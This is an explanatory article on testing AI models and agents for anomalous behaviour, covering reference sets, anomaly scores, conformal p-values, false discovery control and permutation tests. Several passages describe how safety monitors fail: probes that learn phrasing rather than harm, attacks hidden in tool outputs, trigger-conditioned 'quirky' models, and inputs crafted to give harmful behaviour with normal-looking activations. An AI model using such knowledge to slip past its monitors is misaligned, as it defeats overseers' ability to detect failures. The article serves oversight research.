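# Testing AI systems for anomalous behaviour against a reference set

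## What does it mean to test an AI system against normal behaviour?

Testing an AI system against normal behaviour means describing how systems of its kind usually act, then checking whether it differs from that description by more than ordinary variation would explain. This is a form of anomaly detection, a family of statistical methods that banks also use to look for card fraud. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which produce text, and agents, which are language models that can also call tools, such as a booking database, to carry out tasks in several steps.

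The obvious alternative is to collect examples of a failure and train a classifier to recognise it. This works when new failures resemble the collected ones, but it can go badly wrong when they don't, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output. On new prompts from the same datasets, the probes were more than 98% accurate. But a probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that scored 99.4% on familiar data recognised only 0.5% and 0.4% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. The researchers then had another model rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammatical structure, such as changing a question about making a bomb into one about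 making bread. The probes still flagged most of the rewritten prompts, which suggests that they had largely learnt to recognise phrasing.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the same weakness across 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. The metric was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For one model, AUROC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when Fomin left the tested dataset out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. This loss is milder than a collapse to zero, probably because these classifiers had many datasets to learn from, but results varied widely around the average. In one dataset of attacks hidden in tool outputs,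 the classifier caught 98.9% of them with one underlying model and none with another.

Classifiers can sometimes detect kinds of failure they weren't trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for attempts to extract the hidden instructions an operator gives a model. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of the omitted family's attacks on average and raised no false alarms. But the attacks in all four families have the same goal, and a new kind of failure may have nothing in common with the old ones.

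Examples of normal behaviour are usually easier to find than examples of failure, as *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) notes of agent records, so one approach is to model only the normal cases. An expert interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of detecting loss of control over AI, considered this the best available approach to threats that nobody has seen before. The same study reports a mixed record in cybersecurity, where hand-written signatures of known attacks have historically worked better than automated anomaly flags. Similarly, in Fomin's comparison, a training-free baseline that used a distance score was 5.8 points less accurate than the trained classifier, even on datasets new to both. It therefore makes sense to use good examples of the failure where they exist.

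Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, use "anomaly" for any event that disrupts a task. In the statistical sense, an anomaly is a departure from what is usual, so an agent that always fails in the same way is not anomalous. Onnes (2022), in *Monitoring AI systems*, points out that normal behaviour is also distinct from intended behaviour.

### The four parts of a method

Every method of this kind has a reference set, a representation of behaviour, an anomaly score and a decision rule. The reference set holds the cases the tester takes to be normal. The representation turns behaviour into a form that can be compared, often a list of numbers. The anomaly score measures how far a case lies from the model of normal behaviour, with larger values for stranger cases. The decision rule determines which scores are large enough to flag.

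Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a detector in which all four are easy to see. They wanted to catch silent failures, in which an agent stops before the task is done but reports no error. Their agents served simulated airline and retail customers. Of 660 runs, 64 succeeded, and those 64 formed the reference set. The representation was the model's activation just before each action, a list of several thousand numbers. For the score they took the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each of those d numbers over the reference runs, and computed for a step with activations h:

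z = √( (1/d) · Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

Each step's score was its typical distance from the reference mean, in standard deviations, and a run's score was that of its highest-scoring step. The monitor flagged any run that scored above the 90th percentile of successful runs, which allows it to flag about a tenth of them.

The score reached an AUROC of 0.787 at telling failed runs from successful ones. Counting steps alone reached 0.716, and the two uncertainty intervals overlap, so the gain over this crude measure is modest. However, the detector used no labelled failures, either for fitting or for setting its threshold.

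Testers must choose a reference set, which defines what counts as "normal", and they can rarely make it cover everything they would like. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes models trained to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name Bob, but not when it contained the name Alice. The reference set held only easy questions with Alice's name, while the test had to distinguish hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's. The reference set was limited in this way because, in practice, people may be able to vouch for a model's answers only when the questions are easy.

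Representations differ mainly in the access they require. *TraceAegis* (2025), a detector for agents, uses the sequence of tool calls with their inputs and outputs, which an operator can record at the network gateway without seeing inside the agent. Response embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, require only the text. Benchmark answers require only the ability to ask the system questions. Activations require access to the model itself. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compares several features extracted from inside the model, as well as the shift in its answers when the question is rephrased.

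Internal access matters because a model can produce a normal-looking output for an unusual reason. An image classifier may answer "airplane" because of the wings or because someone trained it to give that answer whenever a checkerboard pattern appears. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how its error on each input changes. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for a new input as for the trusted ones, its error on the new input should rise and fall with its error on the trusted ones, so they treat a weak correlation as a sign of anomaly. They avoid measuring distances between activations because attackers can craft inputs that produce harmful behaviour with normal-looking activations. Any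 representation misses something, and Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that every anomaly detector needs some specification of what would count as a change.

A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)), where x is the case's list of numbers, μ is the reference mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. Because it accounts for correlations, this distance can be large for an unusual combination of values even if each value alone is ordinary. Naagarajan and Streif's formula ignores the correlations and divides the resulting distance by √d. Neither score is enough to decide whether a case is anomalous, because a distance of 3 may be rare in one reference set and common in another. Ranking the case's score among the scores of normal cases solves this and gives a conformal p-value.

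### Subjects and observations

The subject is the unit whose normality is in question, and the suspect is the subject under test. An observation is one measured item within a subject. Four kinds of subject come up most often:

| Subject | Typical observation | Typical reference set |
|---|---|---|
| One run of an agent | A step | Successful runs of the same agent |
| One deployment (an agent installed for one client or purpose) | A session with a user | Other deployments of the agent |
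| One API endpoint (an address at which a provider answers queries with a model) | A response to a prompt | Responses from the genuine model |
| One model | A benchmark answer | Other models |

The same record can be a subject or an observation. A customer-service session is a subject if the operator is asking whether something went wrong in that conversation, and an observation if the operator is asking about the deployment as a whole. *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* (2020) takes the second view of readings from many machines, treating each machine's stream as the subject and assuming that an anomaly affects the whole stream.

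Observations from the same subject resemble each other because they share causes. For example, all sessions of a deployment have the same instructions, tools and user base. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that comes from differences between subjects. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 sessions of coding agents in 205 software repositories and found intraclass correlations between 0.08 and 0.16 for three measures, including how far an agent strayed from its stated plan.

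Even numbers that small have a large effect. With m observations per subject and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance of an overall average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent observations. For m = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 20.9. Two hundred sessions from one deployment then give about as much information about deployments in general as one session from each of ten deployments.

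Repeated answers to one prompt create the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a set of 195 prompt identifiers that contained only 75 distinct prompts when paraphrases were counted as one. Treating all 195 as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of up to about 1.6, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

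### The vocabulary of a test

A statistical test evaluates the evidence against a null hypothesis, which here is the claim that the suspect is normal in some stated sense. The p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.03 means that normal subjects would produce a score at least this extreme 3% of the time. It does not mean that the suspect has a 3% chance of being normal, because that probability also depends on how common abnormal subjects are.

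The false-alarm rate is the share of normal subjects that a test flags. Power is the probability that a test flags a subject that really differs by a given amount, so a power figure has to specify that amount. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from an endpoint with text from the model the provider claims to serve, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. With ten samples per prompt, median power was 77.4% against a range of alterations, such as storing the model's weights at lower precision. Power was much lower against the mildest loss of precision, so the test's failure to flag an endpoint is only weak evidence that no such loss occurred.

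Most of these calculations assume exchangeability, which means that if the suspect is normal, every ordering of the suspect and reference subjects is equally probable. Someone who saw the data without the names could then only guess which subject was the suspect. *USAD* (2026), a method for spotting manipulated inputs, relies on this assumption. If the null hypothesis holds, the labels "reference" and "query" are arbitrary, so one can shuffle them many times to see how large the score gets by chance.

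Shuffling is valid only for exchangeable items, and individual observations from several subjects often are not exchangeable. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) gives the example of a medical database with several readings per patient. Readings from one patient cluster together, so a reading from a new patient is not interchangeable with the rest, even if the new patient is ordinary. We can reorder only whole patients, or the readings within one patient. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) turned this idea into a formal condition called hierarchical exchangeability.

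### Two null hypotheses

"The suspect is normal" can mean two different things, and much confusion comes from testing one and reporting the other.

Testing an AI system against normal behaviour can mean testing whether it behaves exactly like a particular reference system. Gao and colleagues write this condition as P = Q, where P is the distribution of the reference model's responses and Q is the distribution of the endpoint's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) likewise tests the null hypothesis that the deployed model is behaviourally identical to the declared one, so any observable deviation is evidence against that hypothesis. This standard is sensible for an endpoint because the provider has claimed to serve a particular model.

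Calling a system normal can also mean that it could have come from the population of normal systems. Dunn and colleagues formalise this by giving each subject j its own distribution of observations, Pⱼ, drawn at random from a population of distributions, Π. A new subject is normal if its distribution is also drawn from Π, so normal subjects can behave differently from one another.

Resting heart rates show the difference between the two hypotheses. Two healthy adults almost never have exactly the same average rate, so with enough readings, a test of the first hypothesis will reject it for nearly any pair, even though neither person is ill. A test of the second hypothesis will not reject it, because both rates lie well within the range of healthy people.

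Larger samples therefore affect tests of the two hypotheses differently. In a test of the exact hypothesis, they reveal ever smaller differences. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study with more than eleven thousand paired trials, points out that at such a size even an effect far too small to matter rules out chance. In a test of the population hypothesis, more observations of the suspect give a more precise measure of its own behaviour, but only more reference subjects can show how much normal subjects vary.

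Some tests compromise by allowing a limited difference from the reference. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) replaces exact equality with a tolerant null hypothesis, that the distance between two distributions is below some margin δ. The tester then has to justify the choice of δ. *KBF* (2026), another method for auditing endpoints, bases the allowance on measurement. A suspect endpoint passes if it stays within the variation that the reference endpoint shows against itself, including reasonable differences in settings and server software. This is closer to the population view, although the variation still comes from a single reference service.

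### An invented example

In an invented example, a company has installed the same customer-service agent for 40 client businesses. It has doubts about one deployment, the suspect, and uses the other 39 as its reference set. It has records of 200 sessions from each deployment, including 7,800 reference sessions in all, and measures the refusal rate, which is the share of sessions in which the agent declines a customer's request. The refusal rate averages 10% (20 in 200 sessions) across the reference deployments and is 16% (32 in 200) for the suspect.

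Here the subject is the deployment, and each observation is a session, represented by a single yes or no for whether the system refused. The anomaly score can be the difference between the suspect's refusal rate and the reference average. We still need a decision rule, which depends on the null hypothesis. The exact null hypothesis is that the suspect's underlying refusal rate equals the reference average of 10%, while the population version is only that the suspect's rate is one that another normal deployment might have.

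## How does a distance from normal become a false-alarm rate?

In the invented example, the suspect deployment's anomaly score is 6 percentage points. That is very unusual if the other deployments' refusal rates are all between 8% and 12%, but ordinary if several of them refuse 17% or 18% of requests. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that anomaly detectors are often good at ranking cases, but that users can't tell from the scores alone how often a given threshold will flag normal ones.

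A high AUROC doesn't settle this either, because it measures only the ranking, not performance at a particular threshold. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested detectors of small defects in photographs of manufactured parts. On one type of image, the best detector had an average AUROC of 0.974, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10% it caught only 70.7% of the defects. Across three random splits of the data, its AUROC varied by about 0.006, while the share of defects it caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

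### Split conformal testing

To give a score a meaning, we need to know how large the scores of normal subjects get. Split conformal testing finds this out in four steps:

1. Divide the reference set at random into a fitting set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the model of normal behaviour on the fitting set alone. This fixes the formula for the anomaly score.
3. Use that formula to score the n calibration subjects and the suspect.
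4. Calculate the conformal p-value, and flag the suspect if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate that the tester is willing to accept.

The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the suspect's) / (n + 1)

In the invented example, the tester could estimate the normal refusal rate from 20 of the 39 reference deployments and keep the other 19 for calibration. If three of those 19 lay at least 6 points above the estimate, the suspect's p-value would be 4/20, or 0.2. The subject of the test is a deployment, so n is the 19 calibration deployments rather than their 3,800 sessions.

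*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to single steps of language-model agents in two simulated environments, one of them a set of household tasks. The paper estimates a reward for each step, meaning how promising the step is, by letting the agent continue from that point several times and recording how well it does. It compares this reward with those of calibration steps to label the step as successful or failing. The bound on labelling errors assumes that the steps are independent draws from one distribution. Steps from the same run share a history, so the bound is safest when the calibration steps and the tested step all come from different runs.

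### Why the false-alarm rate is at most α

The proof needs only counting. Suppose the suspect is normal, and pool its score with the n calibration scores, giving n + 1 scores in total. The numerator of p is the number of pooled scores at least as large as the suspect's, since the extra 1 counts the suspect itself. The test therefore flags the suspect exactly when this number is at most k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

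At most k members of the pool can meet that condition. All the members that meet it score at least as high as the lowest-scoring one among them, so they are all included in that member's count, which is at most k. Under exchangeability, the suspect is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 members of the pool. The probability that the test flags it is therefore at most k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

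Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, obtain the same result as a special case of a permutation test, and stress that tests of this type need the "+1". With 99 calibration subjects and no ties, a normal suspect outscores all of them 1% of the time. Without the "+1", its p-value would then be zero, so a tester who set α to 0.1% would get ten times as many false alarms as intended.

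The ranking keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α even if the model of normal behaviour is poor. A detector that gave every subject a random number would meet this bound, but it would flag abnormal subjects no more often than normal ones. A better model increases the power of the test. The proof does assume exchangeability, which can fail if normal behaviour changes after calibration. The bound also applies to the average rate over all the calibration sets that the tester might have drawn, so a particular set can give a higher rate.

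Ties need some care, as a small example shows. Suppose that nine calibration runs of an agent have these scores:

0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 1.7, 2.3

A suspect run scores 1.7. Three of the nine calibration scores are at least that large, so p = (1 + 3)/10 = 0.4. With the suspect included, the pool has ten scores, three of them equal to 1.7. If the suspect is normal, it had a one in ten chance of being the run with 2.3, which would have given p = 0.1. It had a three in ten chance of being one of the runs with 1.7, which gives p = 0.4. With α = 0.2, the test flags only the run with 2.3, so the false-alarm rate is 10%, below the 20% that α allows.

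If the tester counts only the scores strictly larger than the suspect's, a run with a score of 1.7 gets p = (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, and the test flags four of the ten runs in the pool. The false-alarm rate is then 40%, twice the intended maximum.

Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, study a rule that removes the excess caution without breaking the guarantee. It draws the p-value at random from an interval. The lower end of the interval counts only the strictly larger scores and leaves out the "+1", while the upper end is the ordinary p-value. For the suspect run, the rule draws a random number between 0.1 and 0.4. Under exchangeability, the false-alarm rate is then exactly α, with or without ties. However, two testers with the same data can reach different verdicts.

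### Scoring the reference set in sample

Normal newcomers look strange if the tester fits the model on the whole reference set and then ranks the suspect's score among the scores of those same reference subjects. The model has adapted to the reference subjects, so they lie closer to it than a new subject would. In technical terms, the reference subjects are scored in sample and the suspect out of sample. Testers often make this mistake when reference subjects are scarce and they want to avoid splitting the set.

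With a single feature, the effect is small. Each reference value pulls the average slightly towards itself. So if the values have variance σ², the difference between a reference value and the average has variance σ²(1 − 1/n), where n is now the size of the whole reference set. The difference between a new value and the average has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). With 39 reference deployments, the two variances differ by about 5%.

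The effect is much larger for the Mahalanobis distance with many features, because the tester also has to estimate how the features vary together. Take 50 reference subjects with 20 normally distributed features. Their average squared distance from the fitted model is d(n − 1)/n, where d is the number of features, which comes to 19.6. For a new normal subject, the expected squared distance is

d · (1 + 1/n) · (n − 1)/(n − d − 2) = 35.7

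A tester who flags every new system whose distance exceeds the 95th percentile of the in-sample distances intends a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rate is about two-thirds.

In-sample distances, which are those of the reference subjects themselves, follow a different distribution from the distances of new subjects, even if the data are perfectly normally distributed. *Model-Based Clustering with Sequential Outlier Identification using the Distribution of Mahalanobis Distances* (2025) uses the fact that squared in-sample distances follow a beta distribution after rescaling. This distribution has an upper limit, so with 50 reference subjects no squared in-sample distance can exceed about 48. A new subject's squared distance has no upper limit and follows a beta prime distribution, which has a long right tail, as *New insights into the statistical properties of M-estimators* (2017) describes.

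The proof above fails here because the suspect is no longer exchangeable with the reference subjects. It is the only subject not used to fit the model, and swapping it with one of the others would change the model. The tester can fix this by holding out a calibration set, or by refitting the model for every subject so that all of them are treated the same way.

The same problem can arise without the user noticing. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that the scoring rule must stay fixed and not adapt to the calibration cases or the suspect. They list five detectors in PyOD, a popular Python library, whose scores don't come from a fixed function after training, and warn that p-values based on those scores are not valid. A tester who picks features or settings because they make the calibration scores look small makes a similar mistake.

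### Thresholds from a distributional model

An older approach calculates the threshold from an assumed distribution of normal scores instead of using a calibration set. The threshold is the value that only a fraction α of normal scores should exceed. If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. *Predicting BVD Re-emergence in Irish Cattle From Highly Imbalanced Herd-Level Data* (2025), a study of a cattle disease, explains the procedure for three features. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 7.81, and the tester flags any herd whose squared distance exceeds it.

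The chi-square result requires normally distributed data and the true mean and covariance, but testers have only estimates of the mean and covariance. With 20 features, the chi-square cut-off is 31.4. If the reference set has 50 subjects, about 55% of normal newcomers would exceed that cut-off, even when the data fit the assumed distribution perfectly. The error shrinks as the reference set grows, because the estimates approach the true values.

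Collecting more data will not correct a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose a tester treats the scores as normally distributed when they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer right tail. A threshold intended to flag 5% of normal subjects will flag 7.1%, which may be tolerable. But a threshold intended to flag 0.1% will flag 1.7%, about 17 times the intended rate. The error is worst for extreme scores, which is where a tester who wants few false alarms has to set the threshold.

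Parametric thresholds have the advantage that their p-values keep shrinking as the suspect's score becomes more extreme, whereas a conformal p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, accept that methods based on a full probability model may be more powerful for this reason, especially if anomalies are few but extreme. They prefer the conformal approach when clean normal data are available and accurate models are not. Most AI systems fit that case, because nobody has a well-tested theory of how the activations or refusal rates of normal systems are distributed.

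### Many suspects, one calibration set

An operator will often want to test hundreds of runs or deployments against the same calibration set. If α is 5% and the operator tests 1,000 normal runs, the test will flag about 50 of them. If the batch also contains ten abnormal runs and the test catches them all, about five out of six flags are still false, even though the false-alarm rate is 5% as intended.

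In this situation the operator may care less about the share of normal subjects flagged than about the share of flags that are wrong. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flags that are wrong, counted as zero when there are no flags. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m, and so on, until the largest is compared with α. The tester then finds the last p-value in the list that is no larger than its limit, and flags the suspects with that p-value and all those before it.

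Here is an example with ten suspects and a target FDR of 10%:

| Position in the list | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 to 10 | 0.31 or more | 0.06 to 0.10 | No |

The procedure flags the first four suspects. It flags the third even though that suspect's p-value exceeds its limit, because the fourth's p-value is within its limit. A plain threshold of p ≤ 0.1 would also have flagged the fifth.

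A rough calculation explains the limits. If the procedure flags k suspects, all of them have p-values of at most kα/m. Even if all m suspects were normal, we would expect only about m × kα/m = kα of them to have p-values that small, which is a fraction α of the k flags. This is not a proof, because k depends on the p-values. Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumed independent p-values.

Conformal p-values from a shared calibration set are not independent. If the calibration subjects happen to have unusually low scores, every suspect looks stranger than it should, and unusually high scores have the opposite effect. Bates and colleagues show that, with n calibration subjects, the correlation between the p-values of any two normal suspects is 1/(n + 2) if the scores have a continuous distribution. With 1,000 calibration subjects, this is only about 0.001.

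But small correlations add up, as they do among sessions from one deployment. The formula for the effect of an intraclass correlation gives an inflation factor of 1 + 2,999/1,002, or about 4, for 3,000 suspects tested against 1,000 calibration subjects. This much inflation causes too many false alarms in Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues prove that in large samples with this ratio of suspects to calibration subjects, the method has a false-alarm rate of 20.5% when the intended rate is 5%. They also derive a corrected version.

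The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR despite the dependence. Statisticians already knew that it does so under a condition called positive regression dependence, which loosely means that when one normal suspect has a larger p-value, the others are more likely to have larger p-values too. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal p-values from a shared calibration set meet this condition, again for continuous scores. The FDR is then at most π₀α, where π₀ is the proportion of suspects that are normal. If 90% of suspects are normal and α is 10%, the bound is 9%. They also show that the procedure still controls the FDR with Storey's correction, which estimates π₀ from the p-values and raises α to match.

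Deng and Fu prove that the same bound holds for their randomised p-values when scores are tied, as long as each suspect gets its own independent random draw. They also show that giving the smallest draws to the highest-scoring suspects, a refinement that seems sensible, can push the FDR above its target.

The proof by Bates and colleagues requires the normal suspects to be independent of each other and of the reference data. Twenty sessions from one deployment don't meet this requirement. The proof also covers only p-values that give every calibration subject the same weight. Testers sometimes weight the calibration subjects to resemble a different population. *Almost Controlled* (2026) constructs a case in which this weighting raises the FDR above a 10% target by about 0.188/√n, where n is the number of calibration subjects. With 1,000 calibration subjects, the FDR in that case is about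 10.6%.

*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that the FDR is an average, and that the proportion of false flags in one batch can be quite different. A target FDR of 10% therefore doesn't guarantee that at most a tenth of the flags in a given batch are false. If the procedure flags a single suspect, for example, the proportion of false flags is either 0 or 100%.

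The lower limit on conformal p-values matters more when there are many suspects. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) simulates a search through 200 regions of data, ten of which contain a signal, with a target FDR of 10%. The procedure's cut-off falls just past the ten real signals. To flag exactly ten of 200 suspects at this target, the tenth p-value must be at most 10 × 0.1/200, or 0.005, which requires at least 199 calibration cases. With only 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the procedure can't flag anything unless at least 20 suspects reach it, so ten anomalies would go unreported however obvious they were. Randomised p-values can fall below this limit, but Deng and Fu conclude that they are not generally a substitute for a larger calibration set.

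The number of anomalies the procedure finds depends on the detector and the data. Bates and colleagues tested an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, on seven public datasets with a target FDR of 20% and Storey's correction. The average FDR ranged from 2.5% to 20.2%, exceeding the target in only one dataset, by a negligible amount. The share of anomalies found varied much more, from zero in the ALOI dataset to 98.1% in the Shuttle dataset, with 67.9% found in a dataset of credit card fraud.

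Testers no longer need to program these steps themselves, because Hennhöfer and colleagues have released nonconform, a Python package that splits the reference set, calculates the conformal p-values and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In their demonstration on the Shuttle dataset, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target FDR of 20%, 18% of the flags were false and the detector found 99% of the anomalies. The package can also calibrate an operator's existing detector, but the operator still has to supply normal cases that weren't in its training data.

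## How can one deployment be tested with a permutation test?

A permutation test shuffles the labels on the data to find out how large a score gets by chance. Suppose an operator updates an agent and wants to know whether it now makes more tool calls per session. In five sessions before the update it made 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 calls, and in five sessions afterwards it made 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9. The score is the rise in the average, from 4.4 to 7.4, which is 3. If the update changed nothing and the sessions are exchangeable, all 252 ways of splitting the ten sessions into two groups of five were equally likely. Only two of them give a rise of at least 3, the observed split and the one that swaps the two sessions with six calls, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

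With hundreds of sessions, there are too many divisions to list, so testers draw B random shuffles, count how many give a score at least as large as the observed one, and calculate p = (1 + count)/(B + 1). The "+1" stands for the observed data, as in a conformal p-value.

The meaning of the result depends on what the tester shuffles. For the company with 40 deployments, shuffling whole deployments or the suspect deployment's own sessions gives useful results, but shuffling sessions across deployments gives a misleading one.

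### Between subjects

The between-subjects design tests whether the suspect could have come from the same population as the reference subjects. The tester puts the suspect and the n reference subjects into one pool of n + 1, and then:

1. holds out one subject;
2. fits the model of normal behaviour on the other n;
3. scores the held-out subject against that model;
4. repeats this for every subject in the pool, including the suspect;
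5. counts the subjects, including the suspect, that score at least as high as the suspect, and divides by n + 1 to get the p-value.

This is a permutation test in which the tester moves the label "suspect" between subjects. Only n + 1 subjects could carry the label, so the tester doesn't need to shuffle it at random.

Dunn and colleagues give the general form of this p-value for single observations, and it applies equally to whole subjects. The score can be any function of one subject and the whole pool, as long as reordering the pool doesn't change the score. As in split conformal testing, a poor choice of score reduces the test's power but doesn't make it invalid.

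The design makes better use of a small reference set than split conformal testing does, because every reference subject helps both to fit the model and to rank the suspect. It also avoids in-sample scoring, because no subject influences the model that scores it. However, it requires n + 1 rounds of fitting, which can be slow for a complex model.

The tester has to keep the suspect deployment in the pool while scoring the reference subjects, because leaving it out would break exchangeability. This means the model of normal behaviour is fitted partly to the suspect deployment, but one subject in 39 usually makes little difference. In the example, the suspect deployment's 16% refusal rate moves the fitted average by about 0.15 percentage points.

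In the example, the score is the held-out deployment's refusal rate minus the average of the others, which ranks the deployments in the same order as their refusal rates. If three of the 39 reference deployments refuse more than 16% of requests, then four of the 40 deployments, counting the suspect, score at least as high as the suspect. The p-value is therefore 4/40 = 0.10, and a test with α = 5% would not flag the suspect. This calculation assumes that the company chose the suspect before looking at refusal rates. If the company chose it because its refusal rate looked high, the p-value is too small.

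### Shuffling sessions across deployments

A tester could instead pool all 8,000 sessions, 812 of which ended in a refusal, and repeatedly draw 200 at random without replacement. These samples contain 20.3 refusals on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The suspect deployment has 32, about 2.8 standard deviations above that average, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.003 under a normal approximation. Counting how often the random samples contain at least 32 refusals gives about 0.006, because the distribution of refusal counts has a slightly longer right tail than the normal curve. Either figure looks like strong evidence, whereas ranking whole deployments gave a p-value of 0.10.

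The results differ because the null hypotheses differ. Shuffling sessions treats every session as one that could have occurred in any deployment, which implies that all 40 deployments have the same underlying refusal rate. *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* uses this null hypothesis for its permutation test, stating that all observations in all streams are independent draws from one distribution. This assumption can be reasonable for a failure measure taken from many similar machines. For dependent data, the paper recommends modelling the dependence first and then testing what the model leaves unexplained.

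Underlying refusal rates differ between deployments even when nothing is wrong, because a bank's agent has to decline requests that a shoe shop's agent would never receive. A small p-value from shuffled sessions is evidence that the deployments don't all share one refusal rate, but the company already had no reason to think they did.

Suppose the underlying refusal rates of normal deployments have a standard deviation of 4 points. Chance variation over 200 sessions has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Because variances add, the observed rates have a standard deviation of √(4² + 2.1²), or about 4.5 points. The suspect's rate is 6 points above the average, or only about 1.3 standard deviations. If the rates roughly follow a normal curve, 9% of normal deployments would be at least that far above the average.

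The intraclass correlation gives the same answer. For a spread of 4 points around an average of 10%, it is 0.04²/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.018. This is much lower than the values for coding agents, but with 200 sessions per deployment it still inflates the variance of a deployment's average by a factor of about 4.5. Shuffling sessions therefore understates the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.1, and dividing 2.8 by 2.1 gives 1.3.

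Collecting more sessions makes the mistake worse. The table assumes that the suspect's refusal rate stays at 16%, the reference average at 10%, and the standard deviation of the underlying rates at 4 points.

| Sessions per deployment | Standard deviations above average when sessions are shuffled | Standard deviations above average among normal deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
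| 2,000 | 8.8 | 1.5 |

With more sessions, the figure in the middle column would grow without limit, but the figure in the right column can't exceed 1.5, because 6 points is 1.5 times the real spread between deployments. With 200 sessions per deployment and α = 5%, shuffling sessions would flag any deployment with 28 or more refusals, and about a fifth of normal deployments would have that many.

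Simulations of repeated measurements show even higher error rates. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated tests of whether data from wearable sensors predict a health condition. Each of 20 to 80 participants contributed 8 to 30 related records, and the condition had no connection with the data. A test that treated the records as independent gave false positives in 70% to 80% of simulations, instead of the intended 5%, and adding participants did not reduce the error. When Alve instead shuffled the health labels across whole participants and repeated the entire analysis after each shuffle, the rate was between 2.5% and 10%. Each figure comes from only 40 to 60 simulations, so the exact values are uncertain, but the difference between the two methods is far too large to be due to chance.

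### Choosing the unit to shuffle

Neuroimaging researchers often have several scans per person or scans of siblings, so they use "exchangeability blocks" to define the correct unit to shuffle. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls it "whole-block exchangeability" when the tester may swap intact blocks, and "within-block exchangeability" when the tester may shuffle observations only inside each block. In the example, each deployment is a block, so the tester shuffles whole blocks in the between-subjects design.

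*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends this to blocks inside larger blocks, where each level has its own rule about what the tester may shuffle. In a study of siblings, for instance, the tester must not separate brothers and sisters, because the shuffled data would lose the original family resemblance. If 12 of the company's 40 clients are banks, including the suspect deployment's client, and bank deployments refuse more requests than shop deployments, the company should shuffle the suspect label only among the 12 bank deployments. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves 11 reference deployments instead of 39. Winkler and colleagues caution that such restrictions can reduce power.

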